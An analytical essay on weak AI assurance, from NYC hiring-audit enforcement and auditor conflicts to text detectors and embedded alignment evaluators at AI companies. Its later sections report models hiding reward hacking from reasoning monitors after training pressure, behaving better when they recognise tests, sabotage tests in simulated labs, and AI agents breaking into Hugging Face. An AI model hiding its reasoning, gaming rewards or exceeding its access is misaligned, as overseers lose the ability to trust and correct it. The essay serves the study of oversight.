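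New York City's consumer and worker protection department is supposed to catch companies that break the city's AI hiring law. The state's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined its work between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of problems in handling complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff also reviewed 32 companies the department had looked at and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one problem. The department agreed to adopt most of DiNapoli's recommendations.

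Compulsory certification should prevent the adverse selection that Edelman found, because both good and bad employers have to take part. In New York, weak enforcement let employers choose whether to take part. California could avoid this if, as well as registering auditors, it required companies to register the AI systems that need an audit, so that missing reports would be easy to spot.

### When the assessed company pays

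An assessor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. eWEEK noted that TRUSTe got its income from the sites it certified. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, which both collapsed after auditors approved false accounts. They attribute such failures to auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

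A company can also shop around for an assessor who will pass its product. Suppose a poor product has a 20% chance of passing any one assessor's test. If the company tries five assessors, and their results are independent, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can then advertise. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

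Assigning assessors would remove more of the conflict of interest. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that were legally required to have their pollution audited and normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

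The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show what assignment alone would achieve. It also concerned something a second team could measure again with the same kind of instrument. Text detectors and weapons scanners can also be retested, because another tester can run more essays through the detector or carry another knife through the scanner. It is much harder to repeat an auditor's judgment of whether an AI company has a good safety culture.

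Liability is another remedy, but it works badly when mistakes stay hidden. Suppose an assessor earns $50,000 from passing a poor product, and there is a 2% chance that anyone finds out. The expected penalty exceeds the fee only if the penalty is more than $2.5 million. Repeating a random sample of tests could raise the chance of discovery to 20%, which would lower that threshold to $250,000.

Publishing the method lets outsiders repeat a test and judge whether it was fair. The assessor should still keep the test material secret and replace it after each round.

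Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI that would oversee assessors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in accounting since the post-Enron reforms. An accreditor that only read assessors' paperwork would add another certificate for procedures. It would do more good by retesting some of the products that assessors had passed.

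### When a certificate carries information

A useful certificate for a text detector would be specific. It might state that version 4.1, at a cut-off of 0.7, wrongly flagged two of 1,550 essays that first-year students wrote under supervision, and missed 31 of 300 essays generated by three named chatbots in October 2026. A university could use those figures in its own estimate of how likely a flagged essay is to be a chatbot's work. It could also see what the test left out, such as essays by non-native writers or student writing polished by a chatbot.

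The assessor would also have to publish failures, or at least the number of products it tested and the number that failed. If 40 out of 40 passed, buyers would learn almost nothing from a pass, unless sellers of poor products had stayed away because they knew they would fail. Retesting could show whether that had happened.

The certificate should lapse when the seller updates the detector in a way that could change its results, and a short automatic retest could renew it. A certificate for a weapons scanner should list the sensitivity setting used in the test, because the result applies only to that setting.

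Such a certificate would be most valuable to small colleges and school districts that can't afford a full test, though they should still try the product on a few dozen of their own essays or bags. None of the British, Californian or White House schemes would yet certify a text detector or a weapons scanner in this way. The British roadmap leaves products out, California's audits check compliance with state law, and the White House accord covers only the most advanced AI models.

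## Do poor tools crowd out sound alignment assurance?

Poor tools probably do crowd out some reliable checks, mainly because people stop checking once they have a reassuring result. There is less reason to think they divert money from alignment assurance, which is evidence that an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Schools don't pay for that work, whether or not they buy a text detector. Alignment assurance has a separate problem, which is that even experts struggle to tell good evidence from bad.

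### How bad products drive out good ones

In a 1970 paper, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can lose its good products when buyers can't recognise them. His main example was used cars, and the paper is named after "lemon", American slang for a bad car.

Suppose a sound assurance tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply, while a worthless one is worth 0 and costs 10. Half the tools on sale are sound, and buyers can't tell which. The average tool is then worth 50, so buyers will pay at most that. Suppliers of sound tools would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Suppliers of worthless tools earn up to 40 a sale and stay.

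If *q* is the share of tools that are sound, buyers will pay at most 100*q*, so suppliers of sound tools stay only if *q* is at least 60%. When *q* is 70% and the price is 70, suppliers earn 10 per sale on a sound tool and 60 on a worthless one. The higher profit attracts more suppliers of worthless tools, which can still push *q* below 60%.

But worthless tools can't keep selling for 50 once buyers realize that only worthless tools remain. Those buyers will pay nothing, so the last suppliers will leave too. Akerlof's model explains why a market collapses, but something else must explain why bad tools keep selling.

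One possible cause is that buyers still believe, mistakenly, that half the tools are sound. They will keep paying 50, and if quality stays hidden after use, experience won't correct them. Another possible cause is that buyers also value the tools as protection against blame. Suppose three tools in ten are sound, and every tool, sound or not, is worth an extra 20 for this protection. Buyers will again pay at most 50, so suppliers of sound tools leave. Buyers will then knowingly pay up to 20 for unsound tools that cost 10 to supply, and those sales can continue indefinitely.

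A test that reveals quality can restore the market for sound tools if it is cheap enough. When half the tools are sound, a buyer has to test two on average to find a sound one. Supplying a sound tool creates a gain of 40, so testing is worthwhile if each test costs less than 20. When only one tool in ten is sound, finding one takes ten tests on average, so each must cost less than 4.

Text detectors haven't fit the model so far. Of the three commercial products that Jabarian and Imas tested, Pangram was the most accurate and also cost the least per AI passage caught, so its accuracy evidently didn't make it too expensive to compete. It also helps that anyone with a few hundred old essays can test a detector cheaply.

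### Money, attention and reassurance

A poor tool can crowd out sound work by using up money or staff time, by leading people to think they don't need to look further, or by making them distrust good products too.

Buying a poor tool leaves less money for sound alignment assurance only if both would come out of the same budget. Without its Turnitin contract, Broward County might have paid for more supervised exams, but it wouldn't have commissioned a study of whether a language model deceives its developers. An AI company, however, might buy a certificate for its procedures instead of an outside investigation of its models that would take months.

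Staff time is probably scarcer than money in alignment work, because few people can judge the evidence. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, then updated its review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make. The review was useful, but the same people could have spent that time investigating a model.

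There is no direct evidence that any of the purchases described so far took money or staff from a sound tool. Cal State's records show what Turnitin's detector cost, but not what the chancellor's office would otherwise have bought. To look for displacement in alignment work, researchers could measure how much AI companies spend on outside evaluation and how many safety staff they employ, before and after they obtain a certificate. They could then compare those figures with the same figures for similar companies that never got one.

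The evidence for false reassurance is better. Iraqi police used the ADE 651, a fake bomb detector, instead of searching vehicles by hand, which could have found bombs. Something similar could happen at an AI company if managers released a model without a closer look because of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, a good score on a benchmark that mostly measures general ability. Suppose reviewers normally catch half of all serious flaws. If a meaningless pass leads them to inspect only half as many models, they will catch a quarter of the flaws, and the company would have been safer without the test.

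### Does distrust of bad detectors hurt good ones?

In 2025 the University of Waterloo rejected every detector on the market, though it had itself tested only Turnitin. For the others, it relied partly on a 2023 study by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which 14 tools did badly.

Later tests found much lower false positive rates. Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% of human passages in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, and GPTZero's rate was also under 1% in the 2026 tests by Epoch AI and by Isley and colleagues. The reputation of the 2023 tools had persisted after better ones replaced them.

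This can happen even to a careful buyer. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, someone who has seen 14 tools fail and knows nothing else should put the chance that the next one works at about one in 16. In Akerlof's market, that buyer would pay about 6 for a tool worth 100. But the rule assumes that the new tool resembles the old ones, and by 2025 the best detectors used newer techniques.

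Universities also rejected detectors for reasons that still hold despite the newer studies. Nakajima and Mizuno found in 2026 that Pangram missed 80% of the abstracts that one model had rewritten. Bassett and colleagues object that nobody knows how many essays AI wrote, which would be a problem even with a good detector. Washington State University estimated 1,485 wrong flags using a 1% error rate, which is close to Turnitin's own figure and doesn't come from the 2023 tests. At the 0.3% rate that Isley and colleagues measured for Pangram, the university could still have expected up to 446 wrong flags.

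Distrust has therefore extended to good detectors in at least one clear case, Waterloo, and perhaps in South Africa, where three universities dropped their detectors over doubts about reliability. But it hasn't stopped every institution from using good detectors, since NeurIPS trusted Pangram enough to reject 178 papers. These cases also don't show that people who distrust text detectors distrust evaluations of AI models, which have different buyers and methods.

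### Why alignment assurance is harder to buy

Alignment evaluations are harder to test than text detectors or weapons scanners. A university can run a detector on essays written before ChatGPT, and a school can send a knife through its scanner, but there is no archive of AI models known to be aligned. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether an evaluation catches it, though a flaw they planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that detecting deception means working out what a model believes and intends, which is difficult to do accurately.

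In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls stress-testing a model's alignment "a significantly harder scientific problem". It has tried this on three Anthropic models by placing each as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory, where it could sabotage later systems, for instance by weakening their safety guardrails or adding subtle bugs to the software that oversees them.

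The model may also detect that it is in a simulation and behave better during the test than afterwards. Checking an essay, by contrast, doesn't change who wrote it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

Statistics that work for other tools are less informative when a model can recognise tests. If a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehaviour below about 0.1%. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 tests give any information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 1%. To calculate that limit, testers would need to know how often the model recognised a test, which is hard to measure.

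#### When the warning signs disappear

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can spoil this evidence. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any model it released, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning.

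Developers call such shortcuts reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

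If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Reading the reasoning was still of some use, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

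#### Who can judge the evidence?

A buyer who can't judge a product can hire an expert to judge it. Baig and colleagues tested how well experts and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals in answer to research questions, many of which the model had inferred from 93 proposals by people in an Anthropic fellowship. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

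| Preferences counted | Estimated agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart (the final 92 pairs) | 77% |

Before they talked, the experts agreed hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the final pairs. With a margin of about ten percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

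The 77% is an estimate for the clearest cases, and it depends on the method. Baig and colleagues took the score for each proposal in a pair from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores could come from different people. When they counted only the pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

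The results suggest that a company or government can't settle the quality of alignment work by asking one specialist. However, choosing a research proposal differs from judging whether a finished model is safe, and an expert with months of access to a company should do better than one reading a few pages. Even when experts agree, they can be wrong. A cheap test could keep sound suppliers in business in Akerlof's market, but testing alignment work takes scarce experts a long time, and they may disagree about the result.

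### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work on their premises. This addresses some of the difficulties, because evaluators can study how a company trains and uses a model instead of testing only the finished product. Both companies still control part of what the evaluators may publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

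The first results show how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competitors.

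Readers of METR's assessment at least know what kind of evidence is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Schools that read the public report on Evolv's stadium test had no such warning. METR's readers still have to trust its judgment, because they can't check most of the best evidence.

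Access did give the public a better picture of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speedup was less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

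An earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, went more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The harm from a right to redact can therefore range from slight to the loss of most of the key evidence, depending on the assessment.

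OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. It will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. It may also publicly explain the limits on its work.

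Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is close to validating an assurance tool, because it checks the tests that OpenAI uses on its models.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that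 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

The companies had most of the power in negotiating these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised editorial freedom. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, but information about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator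 that publishes awkward findings may worry that it won't be invited back.

### When failures create demand for better evidence

A more hopeful view is that people eventually lose trust in bad assurance and ask for something better. After the stabbing in Utica, the high school replaced its Evolv scanners with metal detectors. After text detectors produced poor results in 2023, researchers had reason to test them again and sellers had reason to improve them.

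The evaluators inside AI companies are the strongest example. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Altman made his promise in September, after details of the attack had alarmed researchers and the public. By mid-November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. A visible failure had helped bring about a large change within a few months, since most outside evaluators had previously had only an ordinary customer's access.

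Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the attack to argue for going beyond the usual external test shortly before a model's release. It points out that the incident arose long before that stage, so such a test could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks also arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research sells this kind of expertise and gains from demand for it, but its point about timing is right.

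But demand for evidence doesn't guarantee good evidence. A company under pressure can offer evaluators a six-week pilot or a year of full access, and a public that can't judge the difference may be satisfied with either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The hopeful view also depends on visible failures. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and a stabbing in a school can't stay secret. A model that behaves well during tests and badly elsewhere may do so without anyone noticing. In Google's training run, a developer who counted only the model's own admissions would have seen progress and had no reason to ask for better evidence.
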